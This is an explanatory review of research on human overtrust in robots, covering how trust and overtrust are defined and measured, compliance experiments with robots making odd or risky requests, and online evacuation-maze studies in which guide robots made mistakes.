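# Overtrust in robots that give guidance in emergencies and safety-critical situations

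## What overtrust in a robot means and how it is measured

Overtrust in a robot means trusting it more than its reliability warrants, so that a person accepts a risk they would refuse if they knew how reliable the robot was. Undertrust is the opposite error, in which a person trusts the robot too little and ignores good guidance. Emergency evacuation is a common test case for both, because following a wrong direction can be fatal and people have little time to check it.

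In a typical situation, someone opens the door of a meeting room and finds smoke in the corridor and an alarm ringing. They remember the way they came in, but a robot a few metres away is pointing in the other direction. Overtrust is difficult to study mainly because an observer can see which way the person goes but not why.

### Trust as an attitude and trust as a belief

Engineers and psychologists studied misplaced trust in autopilots and factory controls long before guide robots existed. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In the model they borrow from social psychology, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and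 the intention may or may not lead to behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to switch it on.

Lee and See then compare trust with capability. The comparison can be drawn as a graph with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated if it stays on the diagonal, where it matches capability, as the machine gets better or worse. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust. Lee and See call trust below the diagonal distrust, while Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) call it undertrust in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*.

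Calibration is related to two narrower concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much more a person trusts good machines than bad ones. It is poor if the person trusts a robot that is right half the time almost as much as one that is nearly always right. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If a robot answers questions well but navigates badly, a person with high specificity would trust its answers but not its directions. If it navigates well until smoke covers its camera, that person would trust its directions only until then.

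In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform alongside it, so misuse is not always the user's fault alone.

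*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines trust more narrowly for robots in emergencies, as a belief that the other party will act to reduce a risk the believer has taken on. The paper uses "belief" rather than "attitude" because "belief" has a settled use in game theory and artificial intelligence, as evidence about how likely another agent is to take a particular action. This makes it possible to quantify trust. The risk of following a robot is the probability that it will guide the person badly, multiplied by the loss they would suffer if it did. The person weighs that risk against how much they are willing to bear.

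The same authors list the conditions a situation must meet before trust comes into it at all. In the smoky corridor they amount to this:

- If the person follows the robot, how things turn out depends on what the robot does.
- If the person takes the exit they know, the robot makes no difference.
- Good guidance would be better than the known exit, and bad guidance would be worse.
- The person believes that good guidance is likely enough.

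Wagner and colleagues tested whether ordinary people's judgments of trust match the framework. They wrote short stories about investing, navigating and hiring, and asked 128 online participants whether the character's choice showed trust. When a story met the framework's conditions, 93% of answers agreed with the framework, compared with only 66% when it did not. Participants often saw trust in choices that did not meet the conditions, and a researcher watching people in a corridor could easily make the same mistake.

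### Where definitions of overtrust differ

Everyone agrees that overtrust is trust in excess of something. They disagree about what it exceeds.

Wagner and two co-authors described overtrust as misunderstanding the risk of an action by underestimating how bad a failure would be, how likely it is, or both. *Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 article by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes that definition but uses a broader one, which covers cases where people expect a robot to perform beyond its actual constraints and treats reliance on the robot as central. The article grew out of an online workshop with 25 participants from fields including law, philosophy and robotics, who found it hard to state necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust.

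The two definitions usually identify the same people, but not always. Someone may know exactly how often a robot errs but not how badly an error would hurt. That person misunderstands the risk but does not expect the robot to do anything it cannot do. Both errors can arise with children's exoskeletons, powered frames that help a child with impaired mobility to move. In a survey that Wagner and colleagues describe, most parents expected their children to run, jump or climb in such a device. A parent could be wrong about what the frame can do or about what a fall in it would do to the child, and the risk-based definition covers both.

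Mazzola and colleagues aim for "justified trust", which requires that the robot's abilities match what people expect of it and that the robot communicates enough for people to understand its behaviour. This is a stricter standard than Lee and See's calibration, because a person whose confidence matched a robot's reliability only by luck would be calibrated, but their trust would not be justified.

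Automation bias and complacency are often discussed alongside overtrust. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is a lapse of vigilance. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish complacency from overtrust, which they consider more active because the person credits the system with an ability it lacks rather than merely ceasing to watch it.

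### Why following the robot is not in itself overtrust

Suppose a person knows an exit that is safe with probability 0.95, and a robot indicates another that is safe with probability 0.70. The person believes the robot's exit is safe with probability 0.98, so they follow the robot. They expect their chance of harm to fall from 5% to 2%, but it rises to 30%. If they had known the correct probability, they would have used the familiar exit. This is overtrust on any of the definitions above.

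Now suppose the fire spreads towards the known exit, so that it is safe with probability only 0.60, while the robot's capability and the person's mistaken estimate of it stay the same. Following the robot is now the better choice by 10 percentage points. The person still overtrusts on Lee and See's graph, because their trust is well above the robot's capability. They do not overtrust if the definition also requires accepting a risk that they would otherwise refuse, because someone who knew the true figure would follow the robot anyway. A second person, who puts the robot's figure at 0.50, undertrusts it and goes to the known exit, where their chance of safety is 10 percentage points lower.

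Let *r* be the robot's true reliability, *b* the reliability a person believes it has, and *k* the safety of the best alternative. Someone who judges the alternative correctly follows the robot when *b* is greater than *k*. An inflated belief therefore does damage only when *r* < *k* < *b*, and the damage is *k* − *r*. Undertrust does damage when *b* < *k* < *r*, and the damage is *r* − *k*. Because *k* differs between buildings, the same misjudgement about the same robot can be harmless in one building and dangerous in another.

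Those calculations assume that every failure is equally bad, which may not be true. Suppose a better robot's exit is safe with probability 0.97, the known exit is safe with probability 0.95, and a person knows both figures. If the robot's route fails, the person ends up in a locked stairwell (a loss of 10). If the known route fails, the person has to turn round and try again (a loss of 2). The expected loss is 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 on the robot's route and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 on the known route. A person who treats the two failures as equally serious will follow the robot and take on three times the expected loss, despite knowing how often it is right. The risk-based definition counts this as overtrust, but a definition based only on expected performance has trouble doing so.

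### Three ways to measure it

Experimenters cannot observe *b* directly, so they use three substitutes: a questionnaire, the person's choice about whether to use the robot, and a record of whether the person physically follows it.

Questionnaires measure self-reported trust. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people who had just been through a simulated maze if they had trusted the robot when they chose whether to follow it. In pilot studies, some participants felt that disagreeing with the statement that they had trusted the robot meant they actively distrusted it, so the researchers added a third answer, "Trust was not involved in my decision."

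The choice to use the robot is a yes-or-no decision, which participants in that study made before each of two mazes. Its advantage is that participants have something at stake, in this case a bonus of up to a dollar. Physical following is a more realistic test, since the person is in a real building with a real robot and researchers record where the person walks. But both behaviours measure compliance, which is doing what the robot says or following where it leads, whatever one believes about it, so trust has to be inferred from them.

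In the bonus version of the maze, self-reported trust fell by 53 percentage points among the 60 participants who used a robot that guided them badly in the first round, but use of the robot fell by only 30. Robinette and colleagues report that 42 of the 60 chose the robot again, and that 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Many of the 20 said they chose it out of curiosity. Declining the robot's help did not always indicate distrust either. Of the 30 people whose robot had led them straight to the exit, 5 declined its help the second time, and 3 of those 5 had no complaint but wanted to try the maze themselves. When the team presented the same task as an emergency, the two measures fell by similar amounts.

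Robinette and colleagues considered in advance what it would mean if people's reported trust did not match their reliance on a robot. People who rely on a robot without reporting trust may have another motive, such as the novelty of following it. People who report trust but do not rely on the robot may be giving the answer they think sounds right.

Even when the measures agree, the agreement may mean little, because participants normally answer the questionnaire after they have acted. One item in the maze survey read, "My decision to use the robot shows that I trusted the robot." A person who has just followed a robot has an obvious reason to say yes. Wagner and colleagues suspect that this happened in the 2016 smoke-filled corridor study, where most participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. If so, the questionnaire added little to what their behaviour had already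 shown.

### What a study needs before it can call a result overtrust

A study can measure overtrust only if the robot has a known fault, a better alternative exists, and the participant can see both.

A fault that is obvious to the experimenter may not be obvious to participants. Robinette and colleagues tested several robot failures in pilot studies and dropped most of them because participants could not tell that the robot had failed. When the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it got stuck against a wall near the exit, participants did not understand that it was colliding with anything. A person can overtrust a robot without seeing it fail, since overtrust only requires overestimating the robot. But that belief may be reasonable if nothing has contradicted it yet, and seeing a fault gives the person a reason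 to revise it.

How much one fault should lower a person's estimate of a robot's reliability depends on their starting assumptions and on whether the fault occurred in the same task. Suppose a person thinks there is a 98% chance that the robot is sound and errs once in a hundred tries, and a 2% chance that it is defective and errs half the time. Their overall estimate of its reliability is 0.98, as in the first example. If the robot then takes a wrong turn, which a sound robot rarely does and a defective one often does, Bayes' rule makes the two possibilities about equally likely, and the estimate drops to about 0.74. That is well below the 0.95 of the known exit, so this person should stop following the robot. Someone who regards leading visitors to a meeting room and leading them out of a fire as separate functions may see little reason to revise their estimate, which may be a mistake but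 is not the same as ignoring the evidence.

Relying on a robot is overtrust only if the alternative is actually better, and participants in the mazes did not clearly have a better one. They had never seen the building and knew of no exit. Several who went back to a robot after it had failed them said it still did better than they would have done alone. For them *k* was low, so going back may have been sensible.

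The participant must also realise that the alternative exists. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failure to recognise that both an automated and a manual option are available among the causes of misuse. Wagner and colleagues go further and argue that a person who sees only one option has not decided to trust. They apply this to their own 2016 study, in which many participants did not notice the exit sign. The two views are compatible if we treat misuse as a behaviour and overtrust as a belief. A person who follows a bad robot past a sign they never saw has misused the robot, and may be hurt, but their behaviour is not evidence of overtrust.

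Many of these experiments are Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. This method lets researchers study machines that nobody can yet build and stage the same fault for every participant. However, Aroyo and colleagues warn that putting human judgement behind the robot's behaviour can lead participants to credit the robot with more ability than it has, which may produce some of the overtrust that researchers then measure. They point to guidelines for reporting the hidden operator's training, error rate and familiarity with the hypothesis.

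The other complication is demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that reveal what is expected of participants and so influence what they do. A robot that the researchers have placed in a corridor they prepared is such a cue, and so is an instruction like the one in the emergency maze, "Please act as you would in a real emergency!" Participants also know, or guess, that a university will not put them in real danger, which ethics rules forbid. Wagner and colleagues report that several people in the 2016 study explained the risk away as part of the experiment. People who think this way expect bad guidance to do them almost no harm, and they are probably right, so their following the robot is weak evidence of what they would do in a fire. Comparing people whose robot failed with people whose robot did not gives better evidence than the raw share who followed, since both groups receive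 the same cues.

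## People who obeyed odd or risky robot requests, 2011 to 2018

Between 2011 and 2018, several research groups had a robot make a strange, tedious or unwise request and counted how many people complied. None of the experiments below involved an emergency. Whether compliance shows overtrust depends largely on what the participants had to lose, which was usually not much.

### Other people's books, letters and plants

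In a 2011 experiment, a humanoid robot directed participants to move books. Some were in the room with the robot, while others saw it over a live video feed. Both groups readily greeted it and cooperated with the ordinary tasks. The robot also made an unusual request, which Aroyo, in *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, describes as putting books in the trash. People were more likely to do this if the robot was in the room with them. In case viewers had misread its gestures on a flat screen, the researchers also tried a video feed with added three-dimensional information about the gestures, but the difference remained.

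*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots tend to be more persuasive in the room than on a screen. But few experiments compare a live robot with a video of the same robot, and their results do not all agree.

The robot in the book experiment had given people no particular reason to doubt it. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, added visible mistakes. They tested 40 people aged 19 to 60, one at a time, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. In the scenario, each participant was visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a home companion robot was there instead. For some participants the robot followed instructions correctly and drove smoothly to its destination, while for the others it got an instruction wrong and sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

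The robot then asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and log in to the friend's account with a password the robot supplied. People who had seen the faults rated the robot as significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. Novelty, deference or politeness could each explain why they were still willing despite their lower ratings.

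According to Aroyo, 90% of the participants threw away the letters, and everyone in both groups took the laptop and logged in. The faults could therefore have had little effect on compliance. Only four people kept the letters. If the groups were equal in size and all four had seen the faults, compliance with that request would have been 80% in the faulty condition and 100% in the correct one. Even a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The high compliance also limits what the experiment can show, because when everyone accepts a request, researchers cannot tell from compliance whether some people had become warier.

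Accounts of the laptop requests conflict. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Piggybacking Robots* that none of Salem's participants carried out a task that breached digital privacy. Salem's team wrote that people followed instructions that would have breached privacy within the story, which fits Aroyo's figures. Salem's team ran the experiment, so their account is probably the right one.

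Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, sorted the participants' written explanations into three categories, which could overlap:

- 26 of the 40 described something like an autopilot. One thought a request was odd "but did not question the decision".
- 8 mentioned the experiment or said that they would not normally act this way.
- 6 expressed regret.

One participant expected a robot always to give the right answer, assuming that someone had programmed it properly. This belief about the robot's reliability would have been mistaken in the faulty condition. But many of the other explanations don't describe any belief about the robot.

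### Boredom, personal questions and a gamble

The letters and the plant belonged to somebody else. In two other experiments, complying cost the participants something of their own.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) gave participants the dull task of changing the extensions of hundreds of files from "jpg" to "png". According to Discover, the experimenter giving the orders was either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, and both were called Jim. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% of participants obeyed the man, who wore a lab coat, and 46% obeyed the robot.

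The robot had roughly half the success of a man in the same role, but almost half of the participants still did tedious work because a toy-sized robot told them to. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) notes in its review of compliance research that people tried to avoid the task or argued with the robot, and that they protested significantly more to it than to the man. Cormier and colleagues also observed that people may take an unusual order as a sign of malfunction, or may attribute the authority to a person behind the robot. In the second case, they are obeying the researchers through the robot.

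Later experiments give some support to the idea that a robot's position of authority matters more than its body. In *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), about half of the participants kept going under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the type of robot, or of whether people thought it was autonomous, and suggested that its perceived authority was more important. In the two studies in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a coach repeatedly urged people to keep practising a visual search task. The coach was a human, a Nao, a modified Roomba or, in the second study, a Baxter robot. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, which was less than with the human, and neither a human-like shape nor physical presence made much difference.

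The weak effect of presence is hard to reconcile with the book experiment. One possible reason is that the coach had an official role, whereas the robot asking people to discard books had only its physical presence to rely on. But the evidence on authority is mixed. The 2025 review describes one experiment in which people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which they were more likely to comply with a robot that had no authority.

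Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, tested whether a robot could manipulate people to their own disadvantage. They copied the usual stages of social engineering, the practice of winning someone's confidence to extract information or get them to do something unwise. The robot would gather personal details, build rapport by being helpful, and then exploit that rapport.

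The robot was iCub, a humanoid with a child's soft features and large eyes. Participants estimated its age at about 12 on average. The 61 participants were Italian adults with a mean age of 31. Each was alone with the robot in a room furnished like a playroom. To their surprise, it began by chatting with them for a few minutes, while a hidden experimenter controlled when it spoke. It asked for their full name, date of birth, job, Facebook username, and the names of their boss, siblings, partner and pet. The researchers had based most of the questions on those that banks and websites use to reset passwords.

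Aroyo reports in the thesis that 92% of participants answered every question. They rated the questions as unintrusive, at 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant very intrusive. Five said they felt more open with a robot because a machine could not have hidden motives or prejudge them. This reasoning is mistaken, because a robot without motives can still pass on what it hears to people who have them.

The second stage was a treasure hunt in which participants could win €7.50 by finding five hidden eggs within 20 minutes. The robot offered hints, which were always correct. When it pointed to a place, participants moved their search there at least 93% of the time for each egg. They relied on the robot more as the eggs became harder to find.

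Thirty-seven people found all five eggs. The robot then offered them three extra minutes to look for a sixth and encouraged them to try. Finding it would double their prize, but if they failed they would lose everything. All 37 accepted, some before the robot had finished speaking, and 16 found the egg. When asked later whether the robot had influenced their decision, 62% said yes and 24% said no. The researchers paid everyone €15 in the end.

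With 16 winners out of 37, the gamble was worth about €6.50 on average, compared with €7.50 for stopping, so the robot's advice would have cost people about a euro each. They could not have known that in advance, and they had just found five eggs with the help of a robot whose hints were always right. Anyone who thought their chance of finding a sixth was better than even had a good reason to play. It is hard to say how many of the 37 the robot persuaded, because no comparison group received the same offer without the encouragement, and some participants said they were just happy to go on playing.

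The participants' answers to the personal questions are stronger evidence of a danger, because a person cannot take back an answer and a thief could use it. But the participants had signed a consent form that promised confidentiality, so answering was less rash than it would be with a stranger's robot.

### A robot outside a locked door

On evenings in March 2016, Booth and colleagues placed a Turtlebot, a knee-high robot on wheels, at the card-access doors of two Harvard dormitories. As people approached, it said hello in a synthesized male voice and asked them to let it in. A hidden operator controlled it and watched through its camera.

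The residents had reason to be careful. Signs at the entrances told them not to let others follow them inside, and less than a week before the study they had received an email about thieves who got in that way. The university had also received several bomb threats in the previous few years.

The study had 108 participants in 72 trials, some alone and some in groups of two to five. In some trials the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others it carried a box of cookies, displayed the branding of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

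| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, without a disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, as a cookie delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The researchers expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in. People on their own let it out at twice the rate they let it in, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people were equally likely to do either. A sample of 26 people is too small to support that conclusion, and the data are also compatible with residents guarding the entrance more carefully than the exit.

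The disguise had a much clearer effect. People who met the plain robot called the situation weird and said they did not know what the robot was for. When it carried cookies, almost everyone thought it was delivering them, and nobody mentioned an unclear purpose as a reason for helping or refusing. The box and branding did not show whether the robot had permission to be there. Only one person asked if it had card access. The robot repeated its request instead of answering, and that person's group let it in anyway.

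Groups let the undisguised robot in far more often than individuals did. Booth and colleagues suggest that group members felt reassured by one another and kept their doubts to themselves. Most groups did not openly discuss whether to help.

In 15 trials, participants mentioned at the door or in the interview afterwards that the robot might be a bomb. They helped it through the door in 13 of those trials (87%), compared with 29 of the other 57 (51%). *In automation we trust* (Zewe, 2016) reports that Booth had expected people who saw a threat to keep the robot out.

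Some people let in a robot that they recognised could be dangerous, which is worrying, but the study does not show that suspecting a bomb makes people more helpful. The difference was not statistically significant, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. Booth and colleagues asked people who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations", but asked people who had refused why they did so. The first question was more likely to prompt people to mention a bomb. Participants in 18 trials declined the interview, so they had little chance to mention one. Some of the people who mentioned a bomb may also have thought of it only when an interviewer asked about their concerns.

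Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, but some entries may not fit that definition. Anyone who thought at the time that the robot might be carrying a bomb did not hold that belief, so they complied without trusting it. One woman said she had let the robot in only to get a video for Snapchat, which does not require trust either. Trust probably still played some part, because people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38), although they gave that rating after the encounter.

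The study also did not test a human stranger at the door, so it cannot show that people are more careless with robots than with other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. In the file-renaming experiment, which did compare a robot with a human, the human was more effective at getting people to obey.

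### Which requests could be undone, and who would have paid

The requests differ in whether someone could reverse the result and in who would suffer if the robot was wrong.

| Request | Could anyone undo it? | Who would bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Throw away books or letters | Yes, until someone empties the bin | The owner |
| Pour orange juice into a plant | No | The absent friend |
| Log in to a friend's account | In part, but nobody can unsee a private file | The friend |
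| Keep renaming files | The participant could stop, but not recover the time | The participant |
| Answer personal questions | No | The participant, and perhaps the people they named |
| Gamble the prize | No, once the time ran out | The participant |
| Let a robot into a dormitory | Yes if it only wandered about, no if it was a bomb | Everyone inside, including the participant |

Salem and colleagues found that people were significantly less willing to follow an instruction if its effects were irrevocable. This encouraging result suggests that people still use some judgement about actions they cannot undo. But the four requests differed in other ways too. Unlike looking up a recipe before lunch, pouring juice into a plant makes no sense. Participants may have been reluctant as much because the request seemed pointless as because its effects were permanent, just as the dormitory residents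 were wary of a robot with no apparent purpose.

In a second experiment in Aroyo's thesis, 16 people in Japan attended a lesson given by an android built to look like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a famous professor. The android's requests became increasingly improper. It first asked participants to take a seat and pour a glass of water. Later it asked them to go behind a curtain that the experimenter had told them not to pass, delete recordings from a computer and shred documents marked as confidential. Aroyo scored obedience from 0 to 100%, giving only partial credit if the android had to repeat a request. Average obedience was 90% for requests that the group considered socially appropriate and 75% for those it considered inappropriate.

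Participants were less likely to obey requests to delete data or destroy documents. Because the android made those requests late in the session, after many lesser ones, the experiment cannot show whether people refused because the acts were permanent or because they were improper. Still, most people carried out requests that they themselves judged to be wrong, and some said that they could blame the robot if anything bad happened.

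Who bears the harm matters more for evacuation. Under the definition that Wagner and colleagues use, trust involves a risk to the person who trusts. A visitor who throws away a friend's letters at a robot's request risks very little, perhaps an awkward conversation. The act shows that a robot can get people to ignore ordinary manners about other people's property, but not that it can persuade them to endanger themselves. The gamble put only a little of the participants' own money at risk. Only the dormitory case combined a harm that might be irreversible with a threat to the participant's own safety, as a wrong turn in a fire would.

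### Whether participants thought anything could go wrong

Some participants in the 2016 corridor study dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and participants in these studies may have done the same. Eight of Salem's 40 participants referred to the experiment or said they would not normally have acted as they did, and the number may be higher because the researchers did not ask directly. One reviewer of their work objected that trust requires something to be at stake. Salem and colleagues accept the difficulty but reply that an ethics board is unlikely to approve a scenario with real danger. Aroyo acknowledges that the laboratory may have made the treasure hunters feel safe, and that €7.50 may have been too little to feel like a risk.

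This objection especially damages Salem and colleagues' main result, because they found hardly any difference in compliance between people who met a faulty robot and people who met a sound one. Comparing the two groups guards against the objection only if they behave differently. If everyone assumes that the letters are props, everyone will throw them away whether or not the robot has made mistakes. People may therefore have disregarded the faults, or they may have seen nothing at stake that would make the faults matter.

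Still, the assumption of safety cannot be the whole explanation. Participants who were certain they could cause no harm would have had little reason to treat irrevocable requests differently, yet both Salem's participants and the people in the Japanese classroom did. The objection is also weak against the file-renaming experiment, because the boredom was real and no ethics board was going to prevent it. The better objection to that experiment is that participants felt obligated to the researchers.

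Researchers can reduce that sense of obligation by making the request after the experiment appears to have ended. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), the researchers told participants that the experiment was over. While the participants waited for their credits, a robot came in with a tablet and invited them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers recorded how many questions the participants agreed to answer. The participants no longer had a task to complete, though they were still on the researchers' premises.

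This objection applies least to the dormitory study. The residents were at their own front door, had signed nothing, and learned that they were in a study only after they had decided what to do. They may still have felt fairly safe. People in 8 trials suspected a prank, and a student who meets a talking robot at Harvard could easily guess that it is somebody's engineering project. But the student would be guessing at a stranger's intentions without the assurance of an ethics board, and people who take instructions from a robot at home or at work will have to make similar guesses.

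The dormitory study cannot show whether people keep complying with a robot after seeing it fail, because its robot had never guided the residents anywhere or made a mistake in front of them.

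## Online evacuation mazes in which one mistake cost a robot its followers

Between 2012 and 2015, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran online simulations in which robots guided people and sometimes made mistakes. They came to believe that a single mistake would lose a robot most of its followers. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, presented at a 2015 conference, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) described this as a clear result from more than 1,000 participants. Most of their evidence at that point came from people at their own computers.

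### From a simulated mall to a maze

The researchers first worried that people would trust guide robots too little. Their computer models suggested that the robots would save significantly more people only if enough evacuees trusted them, and that the share needed was somewhere between 30% and 80%. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (2012), Robinette and Howard tested whether people would follow such a robot at all. They built a small virtual shopping mall that volunteers walked through in a web browser using the arrow keys. When a volunteer reached a marked spot, smoke filled the screen and a message announced a fire. Three exits with signs were about equally far away.

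Fifteen male student volunteers each went through seven fires in random order. One fire had no robot. In the other six, one of two robot designs guided the volunteer towards one of the three exits. Everyone followed the robot in at least two of those six fires, and five people followed it in all six. Robinette and Howard had expected people to follow at first out of curiosity, but thought that few if any would follow every time.

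In their comments, four volunteers said they stopped trusting the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit and headed for one further away. The researchers had planned those routes, but the volunteers saw them as errors. Six others said they followed the robot only until they understood the building. Because each person saw the same mall seven times, the researchers could not tell whether people stopped following because they had lost trust or because they had learned the layout. The later experiments used many more people and gave each only one or two runs.

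Robinette and colleagues also cited other research suggesting that a robot's mistakes would matter. In a pooled analysis of 11 papers, a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust (a correlation of 0.34). In separate experiments, operators typically stopped using a robot's autonomous mode when it performed poorly.

The closest earlier study had less clear results. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012), 12 people steered a small robot through a maze of taped arrows on the floor while a screen on the robot recommended a route. A hidden experimenter chose the routes, some of which were needlessly long or led to a dead end. Trust ratings dipped after bad advice and recovered after good advice, but with so few people the dip was not statistically significant. Participants ignored only 38 of 514 directions, although the mazes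 were simple enough to solve without help.

### Finding a failure that people would notice

For the maze experiments, which they submitted for publication in 2015, Robinette and colleagues needed a robot that failed visibly, but people in pilot studies were slow to notice the failures. A robot that circled an obstacle had to go round several times before people realised that anything was wrong, and one that circled a large area had to complete at least one loop, which could take several minutes. The robot stuck against a wall and the endlessly searching robot, which some people followed for more than 15 minutes, were no better.

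The way the robot moved may have helped hide these faults. It drove ahead to the next corner, waited for the person to catch up and then set off again, so it appeared to be heading for a destination even when it was lost.

The team dropped all four failures and kept two others that people could recognise. The main experiments therefore measure how people react to a fairly obvious fault. The pilot studies suggest that people may keep following the robot for a long time when the fault is less obvious.

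### Two mazes, for a dollar or for survival

The team recruited 106 participants for the first study and 129 for the second through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person practised moving around, decided whether to use the robot, went through a maze resembling an office floor and answered a short survey. They then decided again whether to use the robot before entering a different maze.

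The robot behaved in one of three ways:

- The efficient guide went straight to the exit and could reach it within 30 seconds.
- The circuitous guide explored many routes and needed about 90 seconds.
- The wrong guide went directly to a corner with no exit and stopped there after about 30 seconds, at least another 30 seconds from the real exit.

In the first study the risk was financial. Participants could earn a $1 bonus in each maze by getting out within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank steadily, reaching zero at 90 seconds. Before choosing whether to use the robot, they saw three examples, in which people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, about 50 cents without a robot, and close to nothing with a bad one. On those figures, the robot was worth choosing if the participant thought it was more likely than not to be good.

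The second study replaced the money with simulated survival. Participants had 60 seconds to leave a building, with a countdown in the middle of the screen. The examples now showed that people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically did not, and about half of those without a robot survived. The break-even point was therefore about the same as in the first study. But the robot now had two waving arms and signs identifying it as an emergency guide, so the threat of death was not the only difference between the studies.

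Nobody told the participants that the robot would perform as well or as badly in the second maze as in the first. In the researchers' examples, following the robot again after it had failed was a worse choice than going alone, but a participant who had seen only one failure could not be sure of that.

### Who went back to the robot

Before the first maze, 90 of the 106 people in the bonus study (85%) chose the robot, compared with 90 of the 129 in the emergency study (70%). Many in the emergency study explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their life. The researchers recruited until 30 people in each study had used each kind of guide, and compared only those people in the second round.

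| Guide in the first maze | Chose it again, bonus | Chose it again, emergency | Reported trust in second maze, bonus | Reported trust in second maze, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 83% | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Circuitous | 70% | 47% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong | 70% | 53% | 40% | 30% |

Some of the emergency percentages come from an earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), which gives a fuller breakdown. In both versions, some counts in the table of participants' comments differ by one from the reported results (the table has 15 people going back to the circuitous guide, not 14), but this doesn't change the conclusions.

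In both studies, self-reported trust fell by 53 points among people whose guide had failed, from about 93% to 40% in the bonus study and from about 88% to 35% in the emergency study. The studies differed in whether people acted on this loss of trust. With money at stake, people went back to a failed guide nearly as often as to a good one, and the gap of 13 percentage points could easily be chance. With survival at stake, the gap was 47 points, which is more striking because the emergency study had already lost its most wary participants, the 39 who declined the robot at the start.

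Wagner and colleagues write that they had expected both trust and use to fall after poor guidance, and that the bonus result made them doubt whether a small bonus creates a real sense of risk. They also write that people who did not trust the robot went back to it because it seemed better than no guidance. The published counts of participants' comments do not support that explanation. Of the 20 people in the bonus study who went back to the robot without trusting it, 12 gave curiosity as their reason and only 2 said the robot did better than they would alone.

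Curiosity is also a problem for the emergency study, where 13 of the 30 or so people who went back to a failed robot mentioned it, more than gave any other reason. People trying to escape a real fire would be unlikely to choose a guide out of curiosity, so even fewer might have gone back if the simulation had felt more dangerous. Robinette and colleagues argue that participants did take the danger seriously, and some comments, such as "Burning building, needed to get out," support this.

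The evidence does not fully support the researchers' further conclusion that it matters only whether a robot fails, not how. In the emergency study, participants had 60 seconds to reach the exit and the circuitous robot needed 90, so its followers died in the simulation, as did those of the wrong robot. In the bonus study, following the circuitous robot used up nearly all of the money, and a person stranded by the wrong robot could earn at most 50 cents. Participants therefore had little reason to prefer one failure to the other.

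### What the correlation of 0.745 means

Robinette and colleagues report that the correlation between trusting the robot and using it was 0.745 in the second maze of the emergency study and 0.422 in the second maze of the bonus study.

Both figures are phi coefficients, which measure how closely two yes-or-no answers go together. Phi is 1 if everyone who uses the robot reports trusting it and nobody else does. It is 0 if users and non-users are equally likely to report trust. These counts reproduce the published values:

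| Second maze | Bonus | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot and reported trust | 44 | 48 |
| Used the robot without reporting trust | 23 | 11 |
| Declined the robot but reported trust | 4 | 1 |
| Declined the robot and did not report trust | 19 | 30 |
| Phi | 0.422 | 0.745 |

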